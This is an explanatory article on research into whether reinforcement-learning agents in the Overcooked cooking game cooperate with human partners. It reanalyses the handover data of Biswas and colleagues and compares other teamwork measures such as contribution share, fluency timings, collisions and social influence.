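# Whether AI agents trained on shared tasks cooperate with their human partners

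## What counts as cooperating in a shared task?

Researchers who study human-AI cooperation train agents to share a task with a person, and they usually judge an agent by the score the pair earns together. A cooking game is one of their most common tests. In one of its kitchens, a long counter stands between the onions and the pots. Either cook could make soup alone, but the two walk much less if one passes onions over the counter and the other picks them up. A person playing there puts an onion on the counter for the agent, then another, but the agent leaves both there and fetches its own from the dispenser. Eventually the person gives up and starts carrying onions around the counter too, and the team still scores because it is still delivering soups.

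In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) had people play games in this kitchen with four kinds of trained agent. They argue that the shared score can hide what happened, because a person may make up for a partner that stands idle or does not adapt. Did the two cooks cooperate? They shared a goal and both contributed to it, but neither did anything that helped the other.

### The kitchen

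The game is Overcooked, a 2016 video game by Ghost Town Games. For their 2019 paper *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified research version whose only objects are onions, dishes and soups. Two cooks move around a small grid. On each timestep, a cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front, for instance by taking an onion from a dispenser or putting it on a counter. To make a soup, the cooks place three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while it cooks, pour the soup into a dish and carry the dish to the serving hatch. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. Each cook and each counter square can hold only one item at a time.

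Other groups have changed only the details. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, had their cooks make tomato soup. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) uses all five original kitchens and notes that the cooks have to coordinate on two levels. They should divide the jobs sensibly (two cooks should not both fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking) and avoid walking into each other.

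Two of the five kitchens matter most for cooperation. One is Counter Circuit, the kitchen in the example above, where a ring-shaped corridor surrounds a central counter. A single cook can do everything by walking the circuit. Passing ingredients across the counter is faster, but *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes that strategy as non-trivial and requiring close cooperation. It is also risky, because a cook who only passes onions produces no soup if the partner never takes them.

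When Carroll and colleagues cleaned up their recordings of human pairs, they discarded games that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. For Counter Circuit, they set that threshold at 180 points, or nine soups, in a game of about 1,200 timesteps. The threshold is only a rule of thumb (they also set one for Forced Coordination, where a lone player can't score at all), but it suggests that one player can earn a respectable score in Counter Circuit without a partner's help.

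In the other kitchen, Forced Coordination, a wall of counters separates the two cooks. The cook on the left has the onions and dishes and can only pass them across to the cook on the right, who has the pots and the serving hatch and can only use what the first cook passes.

### When a task needs both players

Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2016), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, had already defined the difference between these kitchens for planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. In their definition, a problem has required cooperation if the agents can solve it together but none of them can solve it alone. In their example, burglars have to move a diamond from one room to another. Lifting the diamond locks the door, and the switch that opens the door is in the other room. One burglar therefore can't do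 it alone, but two with identical abilities can, and they never need to act at the same moment.

In other problems, a second agent only speeds up the work. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the problem sets in a 2015 planning competition were of this sort, which they thought could make comparisons between planners misleading. In the extreme case, someone could design a very fast planner that solved only the problems that required no cooperation.

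Biswas and colleagues apply the distinction to Overcooked. Cooperation is required in the Forced Coordination layout and optional ("non-required" in the papers' terminology) in Counter Circuit.

However, the label depends on the goal as much as on the floor plan. The 2016 definition doesn't include a time limit. Suppose the goal in Counter Circuit were to deliver more soups than one cook could before time ran out. Both cooks would have to work, but they could work separately, and neither would need to touch an onion the other had carried. A task can therefore require two participants without requiring them to do anything for each other. In Forced Coordination, the wall creates both requirements.

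### What the agents learn from

Formally, the cooks are playing a two-player game with a shared reward. At each timestep *t* the kitchen is in some state *s* (where the cooks stand, what they hold, what is in the pots). The players choose actions *a*¹ and *a*², the state changes, and both players receive the same reward *R*. A player's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Training searches for policies that make the expected discounted return as large as possible:

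$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Strouse and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a 20-point soup delivered 100 timesteps from now counts for about 7 points. The same objective applies to games in which each player sees only part of the state, such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own.

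Agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays a very large number of games and adjusts its policy to make actions that tend to lead to reward more likely. To speed this up, Carroll and colleagues also gave their agents small bonuses for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and lifting out the soup, then reduced the bonuses to zero during training. A cook in Counter Circuit can earn all three bonuses alone, and passing an onion to a partner earned no reward in itself.

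An agent also needs a partner to practise with, and the simplest is a copy of itself. This method, called self-play, has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a lever game to demonstrate a weakness of self-play in cooperative games. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent practising with itself settles on one of the nine and scores the maximum of 1 point every time. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers from each other, so a second agent, trained separately, has probably settled on a different one. If each agent's choice among the nine is arbitrary, the two will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would score far more if both chose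 the tenth lever, but agents trained through self-play don't choose it because it is worth less than the others.

Pairing agents from separate training runs like this is called cross-play. Two agents' cross-play score is their average over both assignments of the agents to positions, and researchers subtract it from the self-play score to see how much an agent depends on private habits. In the lever game the gap is 0.89. In practice, researchers usually run one program several times from different random starting points and treat the resulting agents as unfamiliar partners. To test whether these agents differ enough, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, compared 11 competent implementations, with different coding details, of the training method that Hu and colleagues had proposed. Agents scored 4.85 on average with partners from a different implementation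 and 4.89 with partners from their own, so using a single program seems reasonable, at least for that one method in the one game they tried.

A good cross-play score shows that two agents' habits do not clash, but not that the agents help each other. Two agents that each cooked alone and stayed out of each other's way would also score well. *OvercookedV2* (2025) calls the original kitchens inadequate for comparing methods of coordinating with strangers, and replaces them with kitchens in which agents have to coordinate to earn a high return.

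Researchers ultimately want zero-shot cooperation, in which an agent works with a partner it has never met. The common method has two stages, and its simplest version is fictitious co-play (FCP), by Strouse and colleagues. In the first stage, they trained 32 agents separately in self-play and kept three snapshots of each, taken at the start of training, when the agent earned half its final reward, and at the end. This gave them 96 partners with different habits and very different levels of skill. In the second stage, they trained one new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn at random from this population. The partners were frozen, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

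Three more common agents, MEP, HSP and COLE, follow the same two stages and differ mainly in how they make the partners diverse. MEP adds a training term that favours varied behaviour, HSP gives its simulated partners preferences about particular events in the game, and COLE uses a measure of how incompatible the players are. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) replaces the partner population with varied kitchens. In all four two-stage methods, the new agent still learns mainly from the team's score, whichever partners it practises with.

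### Four ways of "avoiding" a partner

If we say that the agent in the opening example "avoids" its partner, we could mean any of at least four behaviours, which someone watching the game could tell apart.

An agent may carry out the whole recipe by itself. That is harmless if the other cook is also content to work alone, but not everyone is. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues preferred partners who were willing "to let me hand them tomatoes/plates" and found it difficult when they acted independently.

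Ignoring a partner's offers is different from working alone. If the partner makes no offers, an agent can work alone for an entire game without ignoring any. An agent can also ignore every offer it receives and still get no work done.

Agents can obstruct their human partners in corridors. In a ring-shaped kitchen called Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues observed self-play agents that acted as if everyone would travel in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. When a person came the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until they gave way. Soups still get made because the person adjusts, so the score understates how much the agent gets in the way.

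A partner can also be courteous by keeping out of the way. Another participant in the tomato kitchens noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the person moved. A cook in a narrow corridor should keep out of the way, but one that does may still never pick up an onion that the other cook has put down. A training method that stops the collisions may not change that.

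None of these behaviours implies an intention in the agent. Carroll and colleagues call their self-play agents "headstrong" and Biswas and colleagues write of agents that "reject" attempts at coordination, but both groups observed only movement on a grid. The policy assigns probabilities to six actions. If an onion is lying on the counter and the agent heads for the dispenser, training has made that step more likely than the others in that state. The agent need not represent the onion as an offer or the other cook as someone who made it. The human's intention can also be unclear, since a person may put down an onion just to free their hands for a dish.

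### Adding up, handing on and depending on each other

A positive account of cooperation needs some way of describing how the work of two players fits together. Biswas and colleagues take theirs from earlier research on teams of people, robots and software agents, by Singh, Miller and Sonenberg and by Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman. Work is pooled when each player produces something separately and the results are added up, as when two cooks make two soups each. It is sequential when one player's result is what the other needs in order to continue: the person puts an onion on the counter and the agent cooks it. In reciprocal work the dependence runs both ways. If the agent then set the finished soup back on the counter for the person to deliver, each would have relied on the other. (The earlier research has a further category, team-based work, which Biswas and colleagues leave aside. They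 try to measure the sequential and reciprocal kinds.)

Forced Coordination is mostly sequential, since onions and dishes only travel from left to right. But the cook on the left also depends a little on the cook on the right, because each counter square holds only one item. Once the shared squares are full, nothing more can cross until somebody clears them.

The score does not measure how the partners divided the work. Suppose a game in Counter Circuit ends on 80 points, which is four soups. Each cook could have made two, the person could have made all four while the agent stood in a corner, or the person could have passed twelve onions over the counter for the agent to cook and serve. The reward depends on deliveries, regardless of who handled the onions. A higher score would not prove that the partners cooperated either, since one quick cook working alone can outscore two who keep fumbling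 their handovers.

When Biswas and colleagues had agents play Counter Circuit with copies of themselves, the COLE and HSP pairs both earned 120 points, but the COLE pair averaged about ten handovers that contributed to a finished soup and the HSP pair fewer than two. The researchers call these handovers constructive interdependence.

The score is a much better guide to cooperation in Forced Coordination, because every soup there needs three onions and a dish from the left-hand room, which makes four handovers. Teams of a person and a COLE agent averaged 56.87 points in that kitchen, or 2.84 soups, and 11.37 useful handovers, almost exactly four per soup. A close link between score and handovers in this kitchen therefore comes mostly from the wall between the rooms, and it is poor evidence that the same agent would pick up an onion from its partner when it didn't have to.

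## Do trained agents take up a person's offers to work together?

In Biswas and colleagues' experiments, how often trained agents took up a person's offers depended mostly on the kitchen. In Forced Coordination, where a wall separates the cooks, four trained agents used about 60% of the items that people put down for them to take. In Counter Circuit, where either cook can make soup alone, the same agents used between 2% and 30%.

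The four agents were FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, all trained with a varied set of simulated partners. All four played Counter Circuit with a scripted cook that only passed onions. Each agent also played in both kitchens with a copy of itself, with a human proxy (a model that imitates recorded human play) and with people.

The participants were 36 students at the researchers' university, aged 18 to 31. Five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. Nearly two thirds had never played Overcooked. According to the study's appendix, each person had one practice round, then played 16 rounds with trained agents and filled in a short questionnaire after each.

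Besides recording the score, the researchers counted the handovers that contributed to a finished soup (constructive interdependence). They also counted openings, the times a player put down an item that the other could have picked up, and calculated the share the agent left unused.

| Partner and kitchen | COLE | MEP | HSP | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score / useful handovers per game** | | | | |
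| Scripted cook, Counter Circuit | 36 / 0.6 | 43 / 0.8 or 1.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Copy of itself, Counter Circuit | 120 / 10.2 | 100 / 1.1 | 120 / 1.8 | 60 / 0 |
| Copy of itself, Forced Coordination | 200 / 30.4 | 140 / 29.5 | 100 / 22.9 | 80 / 16 |
| Human proxy, Counter Circuit | 100 / 7.5 | 140 / 1.1 | 160 / 4.5 | 100 / 6.0 |
| Human proxy, Forced Coordination | 200 / 35 | 180 / 29.5 | 180 / 30 | 120 / 24 |
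| People, Counter Circuit | 76 / 1.9 | 50 / 0.9 | 41 / 1.4 | 23 / 1.0 |
| People, Forced Coordination | 57 / 11.4 | 44 / 8.7 | 61 / 12.1 | 35 / 7.1 |
| **People's openings that the agent left unused** | | | | |
| Counter Circuit | 70% | 82% | 81% | 98% |
| Forced Coordination | 38% | 40% | 41% | 37% |
| **Useful handovers per soup with people (own arithmetic)** | | | | |
| Counter Circuit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
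| Forced Coordination | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The last two rows, which are not in the paper, divide its handover counts by the number of soups, calculated from the scores at 20 points a soup. The paper doesn't state how many points a soup earns, but Carroll and colleagues set it at 20 in the original game, and the results fit that value. For example, the best team of a person and COLE in Forced Coordination earned 100 points with exactly 20 useful handovers, which is five soups with four handovers each.

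### A partner that only passes onions

The scripted cook gives the clearest test because it only put onions on the central counter for the other cook. The agent must therefore have cooked any soup the team served.

COLE left 89% of the scripted cook's openings unused, and MEP left 76%. COLE averaged 36 points, or 1.8 soups, which take 5.4 onions. Its teams averaged only 0.6 useful handovers, so COLE must itself have fetched about nine in ten of those onions from the dispenser.

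MEP's 43 points correspond to 6.5 onions. The published table lists 0.83 useful handovers for MEP, but the accompanying text gives 1.83. The table in an earlier preprint has 1.834, so 0.83 is probably an error. Either way, MEP fetched most of its onions itself.

HSP and FCP used none of the onions they were offered, delivered no soup, and scored zero. Biswas and colleagues describe this as an entire failure to coordinate, but it differs from COLE's failure. One cook can do everything in this kitchen, so an agent that ignored its partner and cooked alone would have scored something. HSP and FCP failed at the task itself, so their results are no evidence that agents succeed at it without teamwork.

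The two agents can cook there. HSP earned 120 points with a copy of itself and 41 with people. Perhaps a cook going back and forth between the onions and the counter blocks part of the ring-shaped corridor, and these agents never learned to get around such a partner. The paper doesn't examine this explanation.

The researchers also compare each agent with a ceiling, the number of useful handovers the cooks would have made if both had followed the passing strategy. The ceiling is 4.4 for COLE, 6.6 for MEP and zero for HSP and FCP. This is odd, because the most two cooperating cooks could achieve in a kitchen shouldn't depend on which agent was tested there. MEP's ceiling is almost exactly three onions for each soup it delivered, so the researchers may have scaled the ceiling to each agent's score, though COLE's fits less well. If so, the ceiling understates how much a cooperative pair could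 have done, especially for the two agents that delivered nothing.

### Copies and imitations of people

In Counter Circuit, teams of two COLE agents made 1.7 useful handovers over the counter per soup, while teams of COLE and a person made 0.5. COLE had learned a way of passing things over the counter, but it seems to have worked mainly with a partner that had learned the same way, much as the self-play agents in the lever game only matched copies of themselves. The other three agents made few useful handovers even with their own copies, with 0.2 per soup for MEP, 0.3 for HSP and none for FCP.

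The paper states that unproductive exchanges outnumbered useful ones for every agent playing Counter Circuit with its copy, but its table shows two exceptions. COLE had 10.2 useful exchanges and 6.6 unproductive ones, and FCP had none of either kind.

The human proxies were poor stand-ins for the students. Every agent scored 1.3 to 4.4 times as much with its proxy as with people. The agents' ranking also changed. In Counter Circuit, HSP had the highest score of the four with a proxy but came third with people. Carroll and colleagues had a similar problem with their own imitation models, built from a different set of recordings. Most of those models played about as well as an average person in three of the five kitchens, but clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Some got stuck repeating one action, and the researchers had to add a rule that made them move at random until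 they were free.

The rows for copies and proxies deserve less weight than the others. The preprint describes their scores as the results of each agent's best team, but the published version describes the same numbers as averages. All 16 scores are exact multiples of 20, which is expected for single games but unlikely for averages.

Some of the handover counts also don't match the scores beside them. Two COLE agents playing together scored 200 points in Forced Coordination, which is ten soups. Each soup takes four handovers, so the pair must have made at least 40, but the table lists 30.4. MEP's counts are the same whether its partner is a copy of itself or its proxy (1.05 in one kitchen and 29.5 in the other), although its scores with the two partners differ by 40 points in both kitchens.

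### With people

In Counter Circuit, the agents left between 70% (COLE) and 98% (FCP) of people's openings unused, though nobody would expect an agent to use every opening.

Forced Coordination gives some idea of how often people's openings go unused for reasons other than refusal. The cook with the pots has no other source of onions or dishes, so it gains nothing by refusing them. Even so, the agents left 37% to 41% of people's openings unused, perhaps because people put down more onions than the pots could take or because items were still on the counter when the round ended.

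If a similar share would go unused in any kitchen, the difference between the two figures is the extra share that the agents neglected in Counter Circuit: 32 percentage points for COLE, 40 for HSP, 43 for MEP and 62 for FCP. That subtraction is not in the paper, and it is crude because someone in Counter Circuit has more reasons to put an onion down, such as freeing their hands for a dish, and can pick it up again later. The researchers count any onion on the counter as an attempt to cooperate, whatever the person intended. They also say that not every participant wanted to follow a cooperative strategy, so some of the "rejected" attempts may not have been attempts to cooperate.

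The study doesn't include pairs of people playing Counter Circuit together, which would be a better baseline. Carroll and colleagues call the passing strategy "non-obvious", and most of these students were new to the game, so two students might also have left many of each other's onions on the counter. The scripted cook partly makes up for the missing baseline, because its purpose was fixed and COLE and MEP still used only 11% and 24% of its openings. But it can't show how a human partner would have done in the agents' place.

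Teams also differed widely, which the averages don't show. The preprint includes a table, left out of the published paper, that reports the best-scoring team for each agent. In Counter Circuit, the agent in COLE's best team left only 12% of the person's openings unused, and the team earned 120 points. The agent in HSP's best team left 33% unused. For MEP and FCP, the figure was above 80%, although MEP's is identical to its overall average, which could be a copying error.

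The COLE example is a single team that the researchers picked for its high score. Still, it suggests that COLE's response depends a good deal on what the person does, perhaps on where and when they put down the onions. Neither version of the paper describes what this person did differently.

### Who was helping whom?

Most of the useful handovers between FCP and people seem to have come from the agent putting something down, for whatever reason, and the person using it. FCP left 98.4% of people's openings unused, yet its teams with people averaged almost one useful handover a game. If FCP had been the receiver each time, people would have had to put down about 60 items a game, which is very unlikely for a team that served about one soup. This estimate is rough, since the percentage may be an average over games of different lengths.

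That would make the person the one who adapted, which is the possibility the paper's title raises. It would also complicate the preprint's conclusion that the agents do not initiate cooperation. The published table lists people's share of the triggered interdependencies in Counter Circuit as between 52% and 67%. Read literally, this means the agents triggered the rest, a third to almost a half. However, the symbol in the table could also mean a share of each person's own subtasks, and the paper doesn't specify which. To find out who adapted to whom, the researchers would need to report how often people used what the agents put down, as they already do for how often agents used what people put down.

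It's also unclear how much work the agents did. Biswas and colleagues don't report who cooked or delivered the soups, or what a person would have scored alone in the same time. COLE's teams served 3.8 soups on average in Counter Circuit, which could be a good result with little teamwork. FCP's teams served 1.1, which looks like a poor result with little teamwork and may mean that FCP got in people's way. HSP and FCP teams scored higher in Forced Coordination, where the cooks had to depend on each other, than in the kitchen where the person could work alone.

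### Why the score tracks handovers in only one kitchen

Carroll and colleagues used the team's score as a stand-in for its ability to coordinate, because they thought high scores in their kitchens required good coordination. Biswas and colleagues tested that idea by correlating the score with useful handovers in games with people. The correlation was strong in Forced Coordination (*r* = 0.81) and weak in Counter Circuit (*r* = 0.19). Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with handovers accounts for about 66% of the variation in score in Forced Coordination and 4% in Counter Circuit.

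They conclude that the score is a reliable guide to cooperation where cooperation is required. That is true, but the wall in Forced Coordination produces most of the relationship between score and cooperation. Human teams with each of the four agents, including COLE, make about four useful handovers per soup in that layout, so counting handovers there is almost the same as counting soups.

If each soup came with exactly four handovers, the correlation would be 1. The averages fit that pattern almost perfectly, so individual games must depart from it in ways that average out. The paper doesn't report how many games went into the correlation, or whether it pooled the four agents.

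In Counter Circuit, the human teams made between 0.4 and 0.9 useful handovers per soup. A pair that followed the passing strategy throughout would have made three, one for each onion. FCP had the highest rate and the lowest score. Its high rate is little evidence of better cooperation, because its teams made about as many useful handovers per game as MEP's but less than half as many soups.

The low correlation supports the paper's main argument, because the Counter Circuit scores alone give almost no indication of how much the partners relied on each other. But it doesn't show that passing onions is useless. Most teams made very few useful handovers, and a quantity that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything. Testing whether passing raises the score would require a fair number of teams that passed consistently, and there weren't enough of those with these agents.

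### What the players thought

The students gave the agents slightly favourable ratings. After each round, they rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In Counter Circuit, the kitchen where the agents had left at least 70% of the openings unused, "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" averaged 3.33, and "My partner attempted to work with me" averaged 3.31. Both are significantly above the neutral 3 (*p* = 0.0027 and *p* = 0.0057).

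Biswas and colleagues conclude from this that people may feel a partner is cooperating when the team isn't following a cooperative strategy. They say researchers should therefore check questionnaire ratings against behaviour.

That may be right, but it assumes that the students were rating the same thing that the handover count measures. The statement about responding doesn't mention onions or counters. A student might agree with it because the agent stepped aside in the corridor or left them one of the pots, and the handover count includes neither. The averages don't show whether the students were mistaken about their partners or noticed a kind of cooperation that the count leaves out.

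The researchers recorded a rating and a handover count for the same rounds, so they could have tested whether games that score well on the measure are also the ones that people experience as good teamwork. They raise this question in the appendix but compare only the overall averages. If ratings rose with handovers from round to round, people would be sensitive to what the measure captures, even if their ratings were generous overall.

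One result suggests this. Among 24 students with ratings for both kitchens, perceived responsiveness was higher in Forced Coordination (*p* = 0.035), where the agents also used far more of what people put down. The researchers planned the same comparison for ratings of whether the partner tried to cooperate, but don't report the result.

The ratings are also less certain than the small *p*-values suggest. The tests for Counter Circuit used 169 ratings from at most 36 people, so each person contributed several, but the tests treat them all as independent. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so many students must have rated their partner well below neutral and many others well above it. The paper also combines the ratings for different agents, although separate ratings would have been more informative because COLE and FCP behaved so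 differently.

### Problems with the record

The paper's main text says that teams had to deliver three soups within a time limit, but its appendix says that they had to serve one soup per round within 60 seconds. Neither description fits the results, because some teams with people earned 120 points, which is six soups. It's hard to compare these scores with those of other studies without knowing how long the rounds were.

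The number of games with the scripted cook is also uncertain. The averages come from 20 games according to the preprint and 50 according to the published version, but most of them are identical in both. Each soup earns 20 points, so MEP's average of 43.33 can't come from either 20 or 50 games. It would fit 13 soups in six games, or a multiple of both numbers. If there were only six games, the results with the scripted cook are much weaker evidence than they seem.

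A few other values changed between the two versions without explanation. In Counter Circuit, for instance, the figure for useful handovers in COLE's best human team fell from 8.0 to 3.79, and the figure for COLE's unproductive exchanges with people rose from 3.29 to 6.29. The shares of openings that the agents left unused, which matter most here, are the same in both versions. None of the tables includes a margin of error.

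These problems affect the precision of the results more than their direction. Each of the four agents left far more openings unused in Counter Circuit than in Forced Coordination. It's less clear how the agents rank against each other, or whether students at one university, most of them new to the game, behaved as experienced players would.

### Newer agents

The four agents date from 2021 to 2023, and other groups don't yet seem to have repeated the measurements or applied them to newer agents. Later work has mostly reported results that can't show whether an agent takes up a person's offers to work together.

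*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) introduced an agent called TALENTS and tested it with 119 people recruited online, a larger and more varied group than Biswas and colleagues' students. Each person played three four-minute rounds with different agents in one of three kitchens, including Forced Coordination. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of two rival agents, and people rated it above one of the rivals for trust and for how fluently the team worked. But with any agent, a higher score in Forced Coordination would come with more handovers, and in a kitchen where one cook can work alone, it could come from faster solo cooking.

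*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) still includes MEP among the agents it compares with its new method. The new method's clearest gains came in a kitchen where the cooks must complete a longer chain of joint steps before any onion reaches a pot. Two cooks trained with the new method scored 231.7 on average there, against 198.8 for MEP. In another kitchen, where an onion source is close to the pot, two agents trained by plain self-play scored highest, with 800.9 against 775.7 for the new method. These results from simulated games with familiar kinds of partner suggest that the method helps agents learn a task that depends on several joint steps, but they don't show whether its agents would take an onion from a stranger when they could as easily fetch their own.

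## What do other measures of teamwork capture and miss?

Counting useful handovers is one way to assess teamwork beyond the score. Researchers have also measured how much of the work each partner does, how long each one waits, how often they bump into each other and how much one partner's actions change the other's. Three invented games in Counter Circuit make these measures easier to compare. Each lasts the same amount of time and ends with ten soups, or 200 points.

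- In the parallel game, the person and the agent each make five soups from start to finish, and nothing changes hands.
- In the relay, the person puts 30 onions on the central counter, one after another. The agent cooks them, fetches the dishes and serves the soups.
- In the idle-agent game, the person makes all ten soups while the agent stands in the corridor. Whenever the agent is in the way, the person walks the long way round.

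Suppose each player in the parallel game and the relay could have made five soups alone, and in the idle-agent game the person could have made ten and the agent none.

### What the partner adds

An obvious check is to compare the team with its members working alone. To measure a player's solo score, an evaluator pairs that player with a partner that never moves. There doesn't seem to be a standard formula for the gain, but a simple one subtracts the better of the two solo scores from the team's score:

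$$G=S(\text{person},\text{agent})-\max\{S(\text{person},\text{idle}),\;S(\text{idle},\text{agent})\}$$

Here *S* is a pair's average score. The gain from adding the second cook is 100 points in both the parallel game and the relay, and zero in the idle-agent game. The gain therefore shows when an agent is idle, but not whether the second cook works separately or cooks what the first cook passes.

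Subtracting the sum of the two solo scores from the team's score is a stricter test, because the result is positive only if the players achieve more together than they would separately. The result is zero in all three invented games. It might be positive in a real relay, since passing onions saves walking.

The solo score also depends on where the idle partner stands. With the corridor clear, the person in the idle-agent game might have made eleven soups. If the evaluator measured the solo score with the corridor clear, the gain would be −20 points, the number lost by having the agent in the corridor.

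Contribution share needs no extra games. The evaluator lists the steps in the recipe and calculates the agent's share of those completed:

$$C_{\text{agent}}=\frac{n_{\text{agent}}}{n_{\text{agent}}+n_{\text{person}}}$$

A soup takes nine steps if we count fetching each of three onions, putting each in the pot, fetching a dish, filling it and serving the soup. The agent does 45 of the 90 steps (50%) in the parallel game, 60 (67%) in the relay and none in the idle-agent game. But a faster agent could also reach 67% in a parallel game. The share also depends on which steps the evaluator counts. If only deliveries counted, the relay agent would get all the credit, although the person fetched every onion.

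According to Biswas et al., Bishop et al. (2020) counted "productive chef actions" and each cook's contribution to different roles, and Ries et al. (2024) compared the proportions of tasks that people and AI agents completed. Biswas et al. object that such measures record participation but not whether one partner's actions depend on the other's. The two ways of reaching 67% are an example of this problem.

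### Waiting and timing

Research on robots that work beside people has focused on timing. *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) describes fluency as a "coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronised team. Its four objective measures are the person's idle time, the robot's idle time, concurrent activity and functional delay.

Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel (2019), in *MAD-TN*, give counting rules for all four. A player's idle time is the total time in which that player isn't carrying out an action, and concurrent activity is the time in which both players are. Dividing either by the length of the game gives a percentage. Functional delay applies when one player's subtask depends on the other's:

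$$\text{delay}=t_{\text{start}}(\text{receiver's subtask})-t_{\text{end}}(\text{giver's subtask})$$

If the person puts down an onion at timestep 40 and the agent begins its part at timestep 46, the delay is 6 timesteps. A negative delay means the agent started early, perhaps by setting off for the counter while the person was still carrying the onion there.

Isaacson and colleagues add two measures of their own. Concurrent inactivity is the time when neither player is doing anything. Resource delay is the time from when a player is ready to use an item to when the item becomes available. It is positive if the player has to wait and negative if the item was already available.

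Both cooks are busy almost throughout in the parallel game and in a well-timed relay, so idle time and concurrent activity look the same in both. The idle agent is inactive 100% of the time, but if it paced the corridor and the evaluator counted every movement as activity, both cooks would appear busy.

Functional delay distinguishes the relay from the other two games, because only the relay has subtasks that can't start until the partner hands over an item. But an evaluator has to find these handovers before timing them, and finding them is already enough to distinguish the relay.

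Members of a fluent team don't necessarily rely on each other more. *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023) reports an experiment in which 24 people sorted materials in a space they shared with a robot. The participants found simultaneous work more fluent and engaging than sequential work, mainly because they spent less time idle. In a kitchen game, working in parallel could similarly seem more fluent than a relay in which one cook sometimes waits for the other.

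The timings are also an uncertain guide to how fluent a team seems. When Hoffman showed people simulated teams, their ratings correlated most strongly with functional delay, and not significantly with robot idle time or concurrent activity. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, showed videos of a real robot to about 50 viewers for each timing measure, and most ratings barely changed. In their clearest result, viewers thought the team worked more fluently when both partners were active at the same time for 49% of the task than for 28%. Functional delay varied much less between the videos, from 7.7% of the task time to −5.0%, which may partly explain its small effect. Both studies asked people who were watching a team, and someone waiting for the robot may be less patient.

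### Collisions

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures coordination failure by the number of collisions per delivery. A collision is counted when one player tries to move but the other is in the way. In the study, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games with seven kinds of agent in the five original kitchens. The researchers' own agent had the fewest collisions per delivery.

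The measure suits agents like the ones that kept walking into people in Coordination Ring, but it is less informative about the rest of the teamwork. Because it divides collisions by soups delivered, a team can improve its score by delivering more soups without colliding any less, and a team that delivers none has no score. Kang and colleagues also average scores over all five kitchens, including Forced Coordination, where the wall prevents collisions regardless of what the agent has learned.

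Two cooks circling the corridor in the parallel game might collide ten times, once for each soup. Those in the relay might never collide, because each can stay on one side of the counter. The idle-agent game could also have zero collisions, because nobody's movement is blocked once the person has learned to take the long way round. The collision count doesn't include the extra walking.

### How far one player changes the other's actions

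Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, devised a way of calculating one agent's influence on another. They used it as a training reward, but the same calculation can serve as a measure. It compares what player *j* is likely to do, given player *k*'s actual action, with what *j* would be likely to do on average across all the actions *k* might have taken:

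$$I_{k\to j}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^k}p(a^j\mid \tilde a^k,s)\,p(\tilde a^k\mid s)\right]$$

Each alternative action, written ã, is weighted by how likely *k* was to take it. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The average influence over many moments of play estimates the mutual information between the players' actions, which is how much knowing one player's action helps to predict the other's.

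Suppose a person is equally likely to put an onion on the counter or keep hold of it. The agent walks towards the counter with probability 0.9 if the onion is there and 0.1 if it isn't, and otherwise goes to the dispenser. Its average probability of walking towards the counter is 0.5, so the person's influence is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

If the agent went to the dispenser nine times in ten whatever the person did, the influence would be zero, which would reveal the kind of unresponsiveness an evaluator wants to detect. But if an agent avoids the counter when an onion is there and walks towards it when it is empty, the probabilities are reversed and the influence is again 0.53 bits.

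Jaques and colleagues consider influence arguably necessary for coordination but accept that one agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise points out that Jaques and colleagues' reward does not account for whether the effect benefits either agent. A person who blocks the corridor can change an agent's actions a great deal without helping it.

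In the relay, the person should have a strong influence on the agent, since the agent's next move depends on whether an onion has arrived. The influence should be weaker in the parallel game, but not zero, because the cooks still have to dodge each other and find a free pot. If the agent stands still whatever happens, the person's influence on it is exactly zero. The idle agent may still have quite a strong influence on the person, who would take a different route if it moved.

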